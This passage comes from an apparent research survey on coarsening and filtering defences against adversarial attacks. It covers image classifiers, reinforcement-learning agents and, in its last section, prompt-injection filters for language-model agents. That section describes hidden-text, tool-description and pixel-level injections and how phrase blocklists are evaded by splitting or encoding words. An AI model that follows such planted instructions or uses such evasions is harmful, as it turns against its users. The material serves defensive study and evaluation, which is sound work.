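Suppose T rounds one pixel to the nearest multiple of 20, the pixel starts at 127, and the attacker may change it by up to 8 points. Let L(v) = (v − 100)²/100, whose slope is (v − 100)/50. The attacker moves the pixel 2 points at a time in the direction of the slope.

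| Step | Pixel | Value the network receives | Loss | True gradient | Substitute gradient |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 127 | 120 | 4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 129 | 120 | 4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 131 | 140 | 16 | – | 0.8 |

An attack that used the true gradient would never move the pixel from 127. The substitute gradient still points upwards after the first step has no effect. The second step moves the pixel across the boundary at 130 and quadruples the loss.

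The attacker must keep the real rounding in the forward calculation. Otherwise, reaching 129 would count as progress, although the network still receives 120. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute in both the forward and backward calculations made attacks on some defences many times less effective, or useless.

The substitute can also mislead the attacker. The network only receives 120 or 140, and the attacker can't tell the loss at 140 from the slope at 120. If the loss rose slightly as the input increased from 120 and then fell sharply, the attacker would cross the boundary and end up worse off. Wider cells make this more likely. Attackers can partly make up for these errors by taking more steps, but a thorough test of wide cells also needs a search that doesn't rely on gradients.

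For thermometer codes, Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from zero to one with a ramp that starts at the same level.

### Averaging over the defender's randomness

Total variation minimisation picks different pixels every time it runs, so a gradient from one run may point in a direction that doesn't help on the next. The second technique, expectation over transformation, averages the gradient over n runs:

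∇ₓ E[L(x, r)] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇ₓ L(x, rᵢ)

Here r stands for the defender's random choices, E for the average over them, and r₁ to rₙ for n separate draws. The attacker wants a picture that fools the classifier on most draws, and the average gradient points towards one, so the attacker doesn't need to predict the next draw.

One defence resized each picture by a random amount and placed it at a random position on a blank background. Its designers had said that attacking all the possible sizes and positions at once was computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged over a sample of them instead and fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

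Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which means they withstood attacks only because the usual gradient was missing, random or numerically unusable. The methods broke six of the seven completely and one partially. The table gives accuracy under attack for the defences that process the picture first. The budget was 8 points per value except for the Guo transformations, where it was the smallest straight-line budget that Guo and colleagues had tested.

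| Defence | Pictures | Original result | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Strongest of the Guo transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and placement | ImageNet | 33% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients used adversarial training. The version by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same budget. Combining adversarial training with thermometer encoding thus left the classifier less robust than adversarial training alone. The combined defence trained the network against the original, weak attack on the codes, so the network never learned to resist a strong one.

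### Purifying the picture first

PixelDefend, the last defence in the table, is an early example of purification. It uses a model of what ordinary pictures look like to replace each input with a similar but more typical picture. If it turned every attacked version of a picture back into the same clean one, it would be an ideal coarsening. Its designers argued that nobody could attack the whole system, because the gradient would vanish while passing through a very long calculation. Athalye and colleagues got around this by computing the gradient as if the purifier left its input unchanged. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier made it no more robust.

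Newer purifiers use diffusion models, which combine random noise with a long calculation. Either can make gradients unreliable, so a test has to deal with both. If the diffusion model is part of randomized smoothing, that method's certificate covers it. A system that purifies the picture once and accepts the answer has no such certificate, so its robustness can only be tested by attacking it.

### When the adaptive test is too weak

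In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues estimate that the share of proposed defences tested with adaptive attacks, which are designed to break a specific defence, rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They examined 13 defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had been tested this way, and broke every one using only existing techniques.

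A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Some developers also set the attack to maximise the wrong quantity, so even a perfect search might not have found a picture that fooled the model.

One of the 13, ME-Net, closely resembles total variation minimisation. It drops pixels at random and fills the gaps using a simple pattern that matches the remaining pixels. Tramèr and colleagues use it to illustrate several lessons, including the need to attack the processing step and the classifier together and the danger of adversarial training with a weak attack. Another defence coarsened the signals inside the network by keeping the largest values in each layer and setting the rest to zero. Its designers intended this to destroy the gradient.

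A more recent dispute shows how hard it can be to agree on a defence's accuracy under attack. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) describes a classifier that receives several copies of a picture at different resolutions, with noise added to each. It predicts a label from many of the network's layers and combines the predictions with a rule called CrossMax, which limits the influence of any single layer. The paper reports that, without adversarial training, the classifier was 72% accurate under attack on CIFAR-10 and 48% accurate on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories. The changes needed to fool the classifier also looked meaningful to people. Changes meant to produce the label "cat" looked something like a cat, which suggested that the gradient was guiding the attack properly.

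Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its published code and attacked 100 pictures from each collection with a budget of 8. The table shows how accuracy fell as they strengthened the attack. AutoAttack is a widely used package of standard attacks.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---:|---:|
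| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, aimed at a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With averaging over randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest single improvement to the attack on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average, attacking that simpler model, and then testing the resulting images on the original. CrossMax had been hiding the gradient without adding much robustness. Meaningful-looking changes to the images turned out to be poor evidence of robustness, and Zhang and colleagues point out that ME-Net had the same property.

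The first version of Zhang and colleagues' own study was also wrong. It reported accuracy near zero, but the attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round could change the previous round's output by up to 8 points. The total change could therefore reach 160 points instead of the intended 8. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes how Fort found the error, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledged and corrected. The figures in the table come from the corrected version.

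Fort also reports a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger model than the public one. The defence therefore seems to provide some robustness, but well below the original 48%. He adds that some successful attacks changed what people saw. When he showed a lecture audience an attacked picture of a house and a short list of labels, most people chose "road", as the model had. The usual budget is based on the assumption that a change of 8 points never alters the correct answer, which may sometimes be false for very small pictures.

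### A procedure for testing a coarsened agent

This record suggests a minimum set of checks for testing a coarsening step. The examples involve pictures, but the checks also apply to other numerical observations.

1. **State what the attacker knows and can change.** The main test should assume full knowledge of the model and the coarsening. If the coarsening is random, the attacker should know how the defender draws the random values, but not which ones will come next. The statement should include a budget but no limit on computing time. As Athalye and colleagues argue, a defence that takes ten seconds to beat is no more robust than one that takes one second.

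2. **Attack through the coarsening.** The attack should cover everything from the raw observation to the final answer, using a substitute gradient and averaging where necessary. Testing one part can mislead, as it did with the retrained TiTok tokenizer. The tester should add steps and random draws until the result stops changing. Zhang and colleagues saw no consistent improvement beyond about 100 draws per step.

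3. **Search without gradients near cell boundaries.** With plain rounding, only values within ε of a boundary can change what the model receives. The tester can list these values, push a random selection across, and then switch a few at a time, keeping any switch that raises the loss. If only a few values are close to a boundary, the tester can check every combination and aim for a certificate instead.

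4. **Remove the budget.** An attacker who can change everything can replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog, so accuracy should fall to zero. If it doesn't, the attack is failing for some reason other than robustness.

5. **Attack the same model without the coarsening.** The difference between the two results estimates what the coarsening contributes. This also tests the attack. One setting of the adapted attack on dithering, for example, barely harmed even an undefended model.

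6. **Count the best attack on each observation.** Suppose one attack fools a model on the first 50 of 100 pictures, and another fools it on the next 30. Reporting the better attack would give an accuracy of 50%, but an attacker who tries both leaves only 20% correct.

7. **Check the results with separate code.** Zhang and colleagues now save the attacked pictures and use a second program to compare them with the originals and run the real defence. This would have caught their error with the budget.

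A tester can also plant a weakness and see whether the attack finds it. Zhang and colleagues used a method that retrains the classifier's last layer so that every test input has a misclassified neighbour within the budget. A sound attack should find that neighbour every time. The attack that Fort and Lakshminarayanan had used succeeded in only 60% of cases, so this test would have shown that it was too weak before anyone designed a better one.

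Passing all these checks doesn't prove that a defence works. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have beaten all 13 defences, and concluded that nobody can fully automate adaptive testing. Somebody has to study each defence and work out which part is stopping the attack.

### Signs that a good result is false

Athalye and colleagues list several patterns that should not appear if the attack is working properly:

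- **A one-step attack beats a many-step attack.** The longer attack has more chances to improve, so it has probably become stuck.
- **An attacker with less knowledge does better.** Pictures designed to fool a different model cut the accuracy of the adversarially trained thermometer network to 67%, while the supposedly stronger attack with full access left it at 80%. The original paper reported both figures, so the warning was there from the start.
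- **Random changes succeed where the gradient attack fails.** If trying 100,000 random points within the budget turns up a harmful picture, a working gradient attack should have found one too.
- **A larger budget barely helps.** Everything an attacker can do with a small budget is also possible with a larger one, and accuracy should fall clearly as the budget grows.

These signs can reveal a weak attack, but an attack without them may still be weak. It could improve steadily with its budget and still miss the most harmful pictures at every budget level.

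### When making attacks harder is worthwhile

Developers of these defences can reasonably reply that many real attackers know less than the ones in these tests. The best combination that Guo and colleagues tested kept about 71% accuracy, compared with 75% on clean pictures, when the attacker had only an ordinary classifier and knew neither the transformation nor the retrained classifier. Against an attacker who had the retrained classifier, accuracy with single transformations was at most 50%, and against one who also knew the transformation, it fell to zero. Much of the protection therefore came from secrecy and can be lost all at once if the model or its code leaks.

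Random settings are harder to leak because the defender can draw new ones each time. Xu and colleagues randomly varied the cut-off between black and white around the middle of the brightness range. The success rate of the adaptive attack on their MNIST detector fell from 68% to 17%, with no limit on how much the attacker could change a picture. When the attacker prepared pictures to work with three cut-offs at once, the success rate rose to 47%, although many of those pictures looked obviously wrong to a person.

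Slowing the attacker down offers only limited protection. The adaptive attack took about 20 seconds per MNIST picture, roughly 60 times as long as the ordinary version. That delay could matter to an attacker who needs a million different pictures, but not to one who needs a single sticker for a road sign.

Limits on the number of attempts can matter more, especially if the defender notices failures. The MNIST detector flagged 20% of unsuccessful attacks and 4% of harmless pictures. An account that sent 50 unsuccessful attacks would therefore set off about ten alarms on average, compared with about two for an account that sent 50 harmless pictures. An operator could suspend accounts with unusually many alarms before the attacker found a picture that worked. But these rates come from static attacks, and an attacker who knew about the detector might set off fewer alarms. An attacker with a copy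 of the model could also do the whole search privately and send only the final picture.

This kind of protection is therefore most useful for a private model behind a service that limits and monitors requests, provided that an occasional successful attack does little harm. It might suit a photo-sharing site that screens uploads, if people can report what the filter misses. It is poorly suited to a robot sold in thousands of identical copies, because an attacker can buy one and practise on it for as long as necessary.

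## Rounding sensor readings for trained control agents

A robot's mistake changes what it observes next, so an attacker can build on earlier successes, whereas a classifier's mistake on one picture doesn't affect how it labels the next. This risk matters for agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward), which may act hundreds of times in one episode.

### When the readings change but the world doesn't

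Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, call this setting a state-adversarial Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent acting step by step, in which what happens next depends only on the current state and action. The attacked version works as follows at each step:

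1. The world is in a true state s.
2. The attacker picks a false state from a permitted set, usually all readings within ε of s.
3. The agent sees only the false state and chooses an action.
4. The world responds to that action from the true state, and the agent receives its reward.

Suppose an attacker makes a car's positioning system report a spot one metre to the left of the car. The car steers right to correct the apparent error and hits a wall. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) distinguishes this problem, in which only the agent's observations are altered, from another also called "robust reinforcement learning", in which the way the environment responds to actions changes.

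If the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) stays fixed, the attacker also faces a reinforcement learning problem, where the attacker's actions are the false readings and the reward is the agent's losses. The attacker can therefore train an adversary to send false readings when they do the most harm over the whole episode.

The best policy without an attacker may do very badly with one. In a three-state example from Zhang and colleagues, the attacker makes the first two states look like each other. The policy that was optimal without the attacker then earns no reward, while choosing actions at random still earns some. They also prove that under attack there may be no policy that is best in every state.

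The harm has a limit if false readings barely affect the agent's choices. Let D be the most that a permitted false reading can change the probability of any set of actions, and let r be the largest reward, positive or negative, at one step. Zhang and colleagues prove that the attacker can lower the expected total reward by at most

2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · r · D

Here γ is the discount applied to later rewards. The square appears because the attacker has about 1/(1 − γ) steps in which to cause a mistake, and each mistake can spoil about as many later steps. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, an agent can earn a total discounted reward of at most 100, but the bound is 19,802 × D, so it is informative only if false readings change the action probabilities by less than about half a percentage point.

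Undefended agents are much less steady than that. In Pong, an agent that normally won 21–0 lost 21–0 when Zhang and colleagues attacked it by changing each pixel's brightness by at most one step out of 255. An agent they trained with a penalty for letting such changes affect its choice of action still won 21–0 under the attack.

They also found that a weak attack can make an undefended agent look robust. A two-legged walking agent scored 4,620 without an attack and 4,589 under one that used value estimates left over from its training. It scored 914 under an attack that used freshly trained estimates.

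### Bins, codebooks and denoisers on five simulated bodies

Luu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning*, tested coarsening in this setting. They used five bodies in a physics simulator: a four-legged robot (Ant), a one-legged one (Hopper), a two-legged one (Walker2d), a cart that balances a pole (Pendulum) and an arm that reaches for a target (Reacher). The agents received between four and 111 readings per step. The researchers compared three kinds of defence:

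- **Uniform bins** round each reading separately to evenly spaced values.
- **A codebook** replaces the whole set of readings with the nearest of 100,000 to 500,000 typical states. A clustering algorithm builds this list from the states the agent visits during training.
- **Denoisers** are neural networks trained to turn attacked readings back into the originals. The agent uses one only after it has finished learning.

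The agents that used bins or codebooks were trained on coarsened readings from the start, without an attacker. Luu and colleagues then ran five attacks. One added random noise, one aimed for the largest change in the agent's action, and two aimed for actions with low estimated long-term reward. The fifth was a learned adversary, which they describe as the most powerful attack on such agents.

They ran every attack twice, once with an attacker unaware of the coarsening and once with an aware one. The unaware attacker had the agent's network but planned as if the agent received raw readings. The aware attacker also had the network but included the coarsening step in its calculations, using a substitute gradient where necessary. The table shows average rewards under the learned adversary. Reacher's rewards are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

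| Body | Defence | No attack | Unaware attacker | Aware attacker |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ant | None | 6859 | −962 | −962 |
| | Bins | 6543 | 899 | 719 |
| | Codebook | 4785 | 4569 | 4103 |
| Hopper | None | 3476 | 1028 | 1028 |
| | Bins | 3516 | 1774 | 1521 |
| | Codebook | 3253 | 2997 | 2634 |
| Walker2d | None | 6242 | 1782 | 1782 |
| | Bins | 6266 | 5968 | 4019 |
| | Codebook | 5455 | 5211 | 5193 |
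| Pendulum | None | 1000 | 188 | 188 |
| | Bins | 1000 | 789 | 223 |
| | Codebook | 1000 | 703 | 597 |
| Reacher | None | −3.7 | −21.4 | −21.4 |
| | Bins | −3.8 | −17.3 | −19.9 |
| | Codebook | −4.5 | −14.1 | −14.9 |

Uniform bins reduced performance only slightly without an attack, but much of their protection depended on the attacker not knowing about them. On Pendulum, the agent with bins scored 789 against an adversary unaware of the bins and 223 against one that knew about them, barely above the undefended agent's 188. Bins helped most on Walker2d, although the aware adversary still removed about a third of the reward.

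The codebook resisted attack much better than the bins. On Ant, the aware adversary lowered the codebook agent's reward only from 4785 to 4103, but lowered the binned agent's from 6543 to 719. Even with no attacker, though, the codebook reduced reward by 30% on Ant, 13% on Walker2d and 6% on Hopper, with no loss on Pendulum. It also doubled Ant's training time, from 5.3 to 10.5 hours per million steps.

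The denoisers did worst against an aware attacker, who can calculate gradients through them as through any other network. The better denoiser on Ant scored 1646 against the unaware attacker and −150 against the aware one. On Pendulum, the same type of denoiser scored 121, which was lower than the score with no defence.

Luu and colleagues summarise each agent's results as an average of six scores, one without an attack and one for each of the five attacks. By this measure, when attackers were aware of the defence, the codebook improved on the undefended agents by 50% and bins by 20%. A third of the average comes from the scores without an attack and under random noise, which hardly harmed most of the agents. A real attacker would use whichever attack worked best, which wasn't always the learned adversary. The lowest score for Hopper with a codebook was 2369, from one of the attacks on long-term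 reward. For Reacher with a codebook it was −19.0, from an attack that ignored the codebook but that an aware attacker could also use.

Even so, the codebook compares well with training-based defences. Luu and colleagues applied the penalty of Zhang and colleagues to the same learning algorithm and attacked the trained agents with the learned adversary. These agents scored 1021 on Ant, 2504 on Hopper and 4505 on Walker2d, all below the codebook's scores. Without an attack, they outscored the codebook on all three.

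### What the bound on lost reward leaves unproved

Luu and colleagues adapt the earlier bound to coarsening. If T is the coarsening, s the true state and s̃ the attacked one, they show that the loss of reward is at most

ζ · max ‖T(s) − T(s̃)‖

where the maximum covers every state and every attack within the budget, and ζ is a constant. The idea is that if coarsening brings attacked and clean readings closer together, the attacker can do less harm.

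The proof assumes that the agent's average action changes by at most K times any change in its input, and that the randomness in its actions is the same in every state. K forms part of ζ and can be very large for a neural network, but Luu and colleagues don't measure it. The second assumption doesn't hold for the agents they tested, because their learning algorithm adjusts the amount of randomness from state to state.

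There is a more basic problem with using the bound to justify uniform bins. A shift of ε can change a rounded reading by as much as

w · ⌈ε/w⌉

where w is the bin width and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. This is never less than ε. If true readings can fall anywhere relative to the bin boundaries, rounding therefore never reduces the maximum distance in the bound, and it may increase it. For Hopper and Walker2d, the largest change to a reading is twice as big after rounding as before. The bound permits at least as much damage with the bins as without them, unless training on rounded readings also made K smaller.

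The bound also compares an agent that receives coarsened readings with the same agent under attack, so it doesn't measure the reward lost to coarsening itself, such as the 30% that the Ant agent lost before any attack.

### Bins too narrow to block the attack

Luu and colleagues explain the benefit of uniform bins by the margin condition, under which a small change leaves a reading in its original bin. For that to happen with any reading, the bin must be wider than twice the budget, apart from a reading that sits exactly at the centre of its bin. None of their bins is:

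| Body | Readings | Budget ε | Bin width w | Bins within reach per reading | Rounded states within reach |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 7 | about 6 × 10⁹³ |
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 2 | 2,048 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 2 | 131,072 |
| Pendulum | 4 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 13 | 28,561 |
| Reacher | 11 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 6 | about 363 million |

The last two columns are calculated from the others. A reading that can move by 0.3 in either direction covers a range of 0.6, which touches 13 bins of width 0.05 unless the range lines up exactly with the bin edges.

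The comparison requires ε and w to be in the same units. They should be, because Luu and colleagues define both on the same list of readings, and the attacked readings go straight into the rounding step. However, Zhang and colleagues set their budgets on normalised readings, and Luu and colleagues don't mention normalisation. If Luu and colleagues' software rescaled the readings for the attack but not for the rounding, the table would change.

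As it stands, the margin condition guarantees nothing on any of the five bodies. The wider bins the researchers tried would not have helped much. With the widest bin tried for Hopper, 0.2, all 11 readings would be safe in about one step in four million if they were independent and evenly spread. Bins that were too wide also sharply lowered Hopper's reward even without an attack.

The gain from bins must therefore have another source. Training only on rounded readings may have taught the network to respond less sharply. Rounding may also have disrupted the attacker's balanced small changes, as coarse rounding does with pictures. Or the attacks may have failed to find the worst inputs. If the trained agent stayed as robust with the rounding removed, the gain would be due to training.

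A codebook can block some attacks that bins don't, because it rounds all the readings together to the nearest codeword. If every codeword has nearly the same value for some reading, changing that reading adds nearly the same amount to the distance from each codeword, so it hardly affects which one is nearest. An attacker would have to change the readings in combinations that make one typical state look like another.

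The codebook sizes fit this explanation. Ant's 500,000 codewords for 111 readings are as many as a grid with only 1.1 levels per reading would have, while Pendulum's 300,000 codewords for four readings correspond to 23 levels per reading. Under the aware adversary, the Ant agent kept 86% of its reward and the Pendulum agent kept 60%. However, their budgets also differed, and Luu and colleagues didn't test the explanation.

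A codebook can also provide a certificate at individual steps. If c* is the codeword nearest to the readings s, no attack within the budget can change it as long as every other codeword c satisfies

‖s − c‖² − ‖s − c*‖² > 2ε · ‖c − c*‖₁

The left side uses straight-line distance, and ‖ ‖₁ on the right sums the absolute differences between the two codewords. A tester could check this condition at each step of an episode with one pass through the codebook. If it held at every step, no attack within the budget could affect the episode. Luu and colleagues report only attack results, so the share of steps that would pass is unknown.

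### Attacks that remain untried

The gradient searches in these experiments took ten steps each. Adding longer searches with many random starting points would take little compute. More importantly, one of the attacks has a flaw that coarsening makes worse. It tries to increase the difference between the agent's actions on clean and attacked readings. While both readings fall in the same cell, that difference is zero, its minimum, so even a substitute gradient is zero. Zhang and colleagues noted the same problem at the starting point of an attack on an undefended agent, where a little random noise is enough to start the search. With a codebook, the noise must be large enough to move the reading into another cell.

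The results show one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list, which is that an attacker does better with less knowledge. With codebooks, the attack on the agent's actions did less harm on four of the five bodies when the attacker knew about the defence. Most of these differences are smaller than the variation between training runs, but for Reacher the average reward was −15.8 when the attacker knew about the defence and −19.0 when it did not.

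Searching without gradients would avoid the problem, and on some of these tasks the search could cover every rounded state an attacker can produce. In Hopper, an attacker can make the agent see only about 2,048 rounded states at each step. A tester could run the policy on all of them to find the most harmful action, or prove that none of them changes the action much. Pendulum and Walker2d would take more computation, but checking every state is still feasible. The most harmful action at one step may not be the worst for the whole episode, so a learned adversary could use this search to carry out a longer-term plan.

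Other researchers have developed attacks that Luu and colleagues didn't try. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control* describes an attacker who learns a model of how the body moves and plans with it. *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (2024) derives two attacks and focuses on the family of learning algorithms that Luu and colleagues used. Nobody appears to have published an independent re-evaluation of the codebook. Its results are the most promising for coarsened control agents, but they should count as upper estimates of its robustness.

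### Hiding a reading instead of rounding it

Replacing a sensor reading with a constant rounds all its possible values to the same number, so an attacker gains nothing by changing the reading, however large a change they can make. How much this hurts the agent's performance depends on how much it needed the reading.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, measured both effects in games between simulated humanoid robots. Their attacker could change the victim's readings only by moving the opponent's body, whose joint positions the victim observed. In one game, a blocker tries to stop a runner from reaching a finish line. The researchers trained an adversarial blocker against a fixed runner, using less than 3% as much experience as the runner's own training. The blocker never learned to stand up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner usually fell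 over without being touched.

The researchers then masked the runner's view by fixing the opponent's position at a typical starting value. They used the same adversarial blocker against both versions:

| Runner | Normal blocker wins | Adversarial blocker wins |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sees the opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Opponent's position masked | 78% | 1% |

Masking nearly eliminated this attack, which shows that the blocker had been winning by affecting what the runner saw. But masking also made the runner much worse against an opponent that actually tried to block it. On these figures, the masked runner would win more games overall only if more than about 27% of its opponents were adversarial.

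The 1% figure applies only to a blocker trained against an unmasked runner. Gleave and colleagues report no new adversary trained against the masked runner, so they tested only a static attack, one not adapted to the masking. Another of their experiments suggests what a new adversary might do. When they retrained the unmasked runner against the original adversary, the adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. But new adversaries trained against the retrained runners won at least as often as the original had. They lay down and tripped the runner, which masking can't prevent because the opponent's body is still in the way.

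*Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) later produced adversarial opponents that won or drew significantly more often than those from earlier methods. Retraining victim agents against these opponents also made them more resistant to adversaries from other methods.

Gleave and colleagues suspected that an agent becomes more vulnerable as the attacker controls more of its readings. In sumo matches between four-legged robots, the adversary controlled 15 of the victim's readings and did much worse than in matches between humanoids, where it controlled 24. This comparison is only suggestive, because a four-legged body may also be harder to topple.

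### Charging the agent for each bit it uses

A designer who doesn't know which readings to hide can let the agent work it out. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, do this by charging the agent for information. The agent turns each observation into a short internal summary, but first predicts that summary from the previous one and its last action. It then pays for whatever the observation adds to the prediction:

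reward = task reward − λ · [log(probability after looking) − log(probability before looking)]

Here λ is the penalty per bit, and both probabilities refer to the summary the agent ends up with. The penalty is λ, for one bit, if the agent gave that summary a probability of one half before looking and is certain afterwards, and zero if it was already certain.

Limiting the information an agent uses changes its behaviour as well as its use of sensors. In a driving simulation, agents with tight information limits overtook less and kept farther from the car in front, because driving close requires knowing precisely where other cars are. On the two-legged walker, an agent limited to 0.3 bits per observation scored 3,562, while an agent with an ordinary information limit that didn't use predictions scored about 530 at the same rate.

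Eysenbach and colleagues attacked a four-legged agent by altering its observations at every step, and versions that used fewer bits earned more reward. When they instead disturbed the state of its body, agents using three or more bits flipped over, while those using fewer stayed upright. They describe this robustness as modest and don't claim that compression is the best way to achieve it. They also accept that agents using few bits will often earn less reward on the tasks they trained for.

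A low bit rate doesn't limit what an attacker can do, because the rate is an average over normal operation. Suppose an agent ignores its camera except for one rare pattern, which makes it brake hard. If the pattern appears once in a million frames, it adds only about 0.00002 bits per frame to the average, but an attacker who can produce it can make the agent brake hard.

Eysenbach and colleagues prove a guarantee for an agent that loses all its observations and has to act on predictions. Its expected reward falls by at most R·√(C/2), where R is the largest possible total reward and C is the information used per episode, in nats. This bound is informative only when C is below 2 nats, or about 2.9 bits. An agent using 0.3 bits per observation would pass that limit after ten observations.

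### Where rounded controllers come with proofs

Control engineers have a way to prove that a controller works with rounded readings. It differs from the margin condition in that readings may change cells, as long as the controller's response is safe in every case. Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, describe a method that starts from a mathematical model of the machine:

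1. Cover the range of possible states with cells.
2. For each cell and each available action, calculate a set of states that is certain to include everywhere the machine could go next, allowing for disturbances. Record every cell that this set touches.
3. Search this finite model for a rule that meets the requirements whichever recorded cell comes next.
4. In operation, give the controller only the current cell and let it apply the rule.

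The third step is possible because the cells form a finite model of the machine. *Quantitative Implementation Strategies for Safety Controllers* (2017) explains that a real state corresponds to whichever cells contain it.

The method of Reissig and colleagues can also allow for measurement errors. Suppose a robot must not pass the 10-metre mark on a ledge, its cells are one metre long, and its sensor reports that it is in the cell from 8 to 9 metres. With a perfect sensor, moving forward one metre would be safe, because the robot would end up no further than 10 metres. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.1 metres, the robot might be at 9.1 metres and would go over the edge. The search therefore rules out that move and chooses a shorter one. The proof covers every error up to 0.1 metres, whether it comes from noise or from an attacker who can shift the reading by that much.

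Unlike a certificate for one step, this protection covers the whole run, and it limits what the machine does rather than what the controller sees. But it needs a reliable model of the machine and its disturbances, which designers often lack when they turn to reinforcement learning. The search for a rule also fails if no rule can meet the requirements despite the assumed errors.

The number of cells limits the method to machines with few state variables. Reissig and colleagues demonstrate it on steering a vehicle along a path and landing an aircraft, and note that such models can have millions of states and billions of transitions. With 100 cells per variable, three variables require a million cells. Hopper's 11 readings would require 10²², and Ant's 111 would require 10²²².

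## Filtering the pages and messages that language-model agents read

The proofs for rounded controllers assume a limit on how far an attacker can shift a reading. No such limit applies to text, where one added sentence can carry a complete instruction.

Filters for language-model agents delete or rewrite text instead of rounding it. The share of a page that a filter removes is a poor measure of how well it protects the agent. Suppose a filter deleted 60% of lines at random. A single planted line would survive 40% of the time, and at least one of ten identical lines would survive 99.4% of the time. Real filters choose lines by their content, so an attacker can do even better by planting one line of the kind the filter keeps.

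Filtering gives a guarantee if a fixed rule deletes every part of the page that the attacker can write to. Pages that differ only in those parts then form one cell, so the reachable set has a single member. The guarantee no longer holds if the attacker can also write to a part that the filter keeps.

### Stripping markup and invisible characters

The simplest filters follow fixed rules. A program can delete the comments, scripts and style settings from a page's HTML, along with Unicode characters that are invisible on screen but still reach the model as text. This removes places where an attacker could hide text from a person looking at the page. An attacker can still get past the filter by writing in the visible part of the page, as any customer can on a shop's site or any member can on a forum.

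Few published attacks rely on the hiding methods that these rules block. Of the 37 attack papers in the survey by Wang and colleagues, 27 describe attacks designed to keep the planted text from being noticed, but only three of those attacks used unusual encodings and three used images. The others buried the text in a long context or used an automated search to find wording that looks meaningless to people.

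Some filters also block a list of phrases that often appear in attacks, but no finite list can cover every way to word an instruction. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) cites earlier work by Greshake and colleagues showing that splitting words or encoding the text gets past most such filters.

A filter must also cover every channel through which text reaches the agent. The same paper describes how the security company Invariant Labs placed an instruction in the description of a tool. Agents read these descriptions to learn what each tool does, so a filter that processes only web pages and tool outputs would miss such an instruction.

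### Page code, outlines and screenshots

The choice between HTML, an accessibility tree and a screenshot is itself a choice of coarsening. Each form leaves out different material, which follows from how browsers produce it:

| What the attacker adds | In the HTML? | In the accessibility tree? | In the screenshot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A comment in the page's code | Yes | No | No |
| Text in the same colour as its background | Yes | Usually | No |
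| A written description attached to an image | Yes | Usually | No |
| Slight changes to the pixels on screen | Only the script that makes them | No | Yes |
| A visible review or message | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it is on screen |

Giving an agent a screenshot instead of HTML removes several places to hide an attack but adds one, the image's pixel values. *WebSentinel* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called WebInject that changes a page's pixels too slightly for people to notice and can make an agent that works from screenshots take an action the attacker chose. All three forms of the page still include visible reviews.

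*WebSentinel* compares detectors rather than agents. Detectors that read a page's text look mainly for explicit instructions, so they did badly when an attack contained none, as when an attacker adds a second copy of a form to collect personal details. They could also miss an instruction surrounded by a lot of harmless text. Detectors that examine screenshots missed attacks that didn't noticeably alter the layout. *WebSentinel* proposes a detector that works from the HTML. It picks out segments that attackers often use, such as pop-ups, forms, comments and scripts that alter pixels, and asks a language model whether each one fits the rest of the page. Its accuracy was 12 percentage points higher than the best earlier detector's.

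These results don't show which form is safest for an agent. Showing that would require attacking the same agent on the same pages through each form, and measuring how well it performs when not under attack. An agent that works poorly with one form may fail at the attacker's task for the same reason it fails at the user's. Kerboua and colleagues borrow the phrase "security by incompetence" for this effect.

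### Keeping only the lines that matter to the task

A relevance filter is meant to remove planted text along with everything else the task doesn't need. Kerboua and colleagues' FocusAgent numbers the lines of the accessibility tree and gives them to a small language model together with the user's goal. The small model returns the ranges of lines to keep, and a program deletes the rest, leaving a note of how many lines it removed. The remaining lines reach the agent word for word, so the filter doesn't weaken a planted instruction that gets through.

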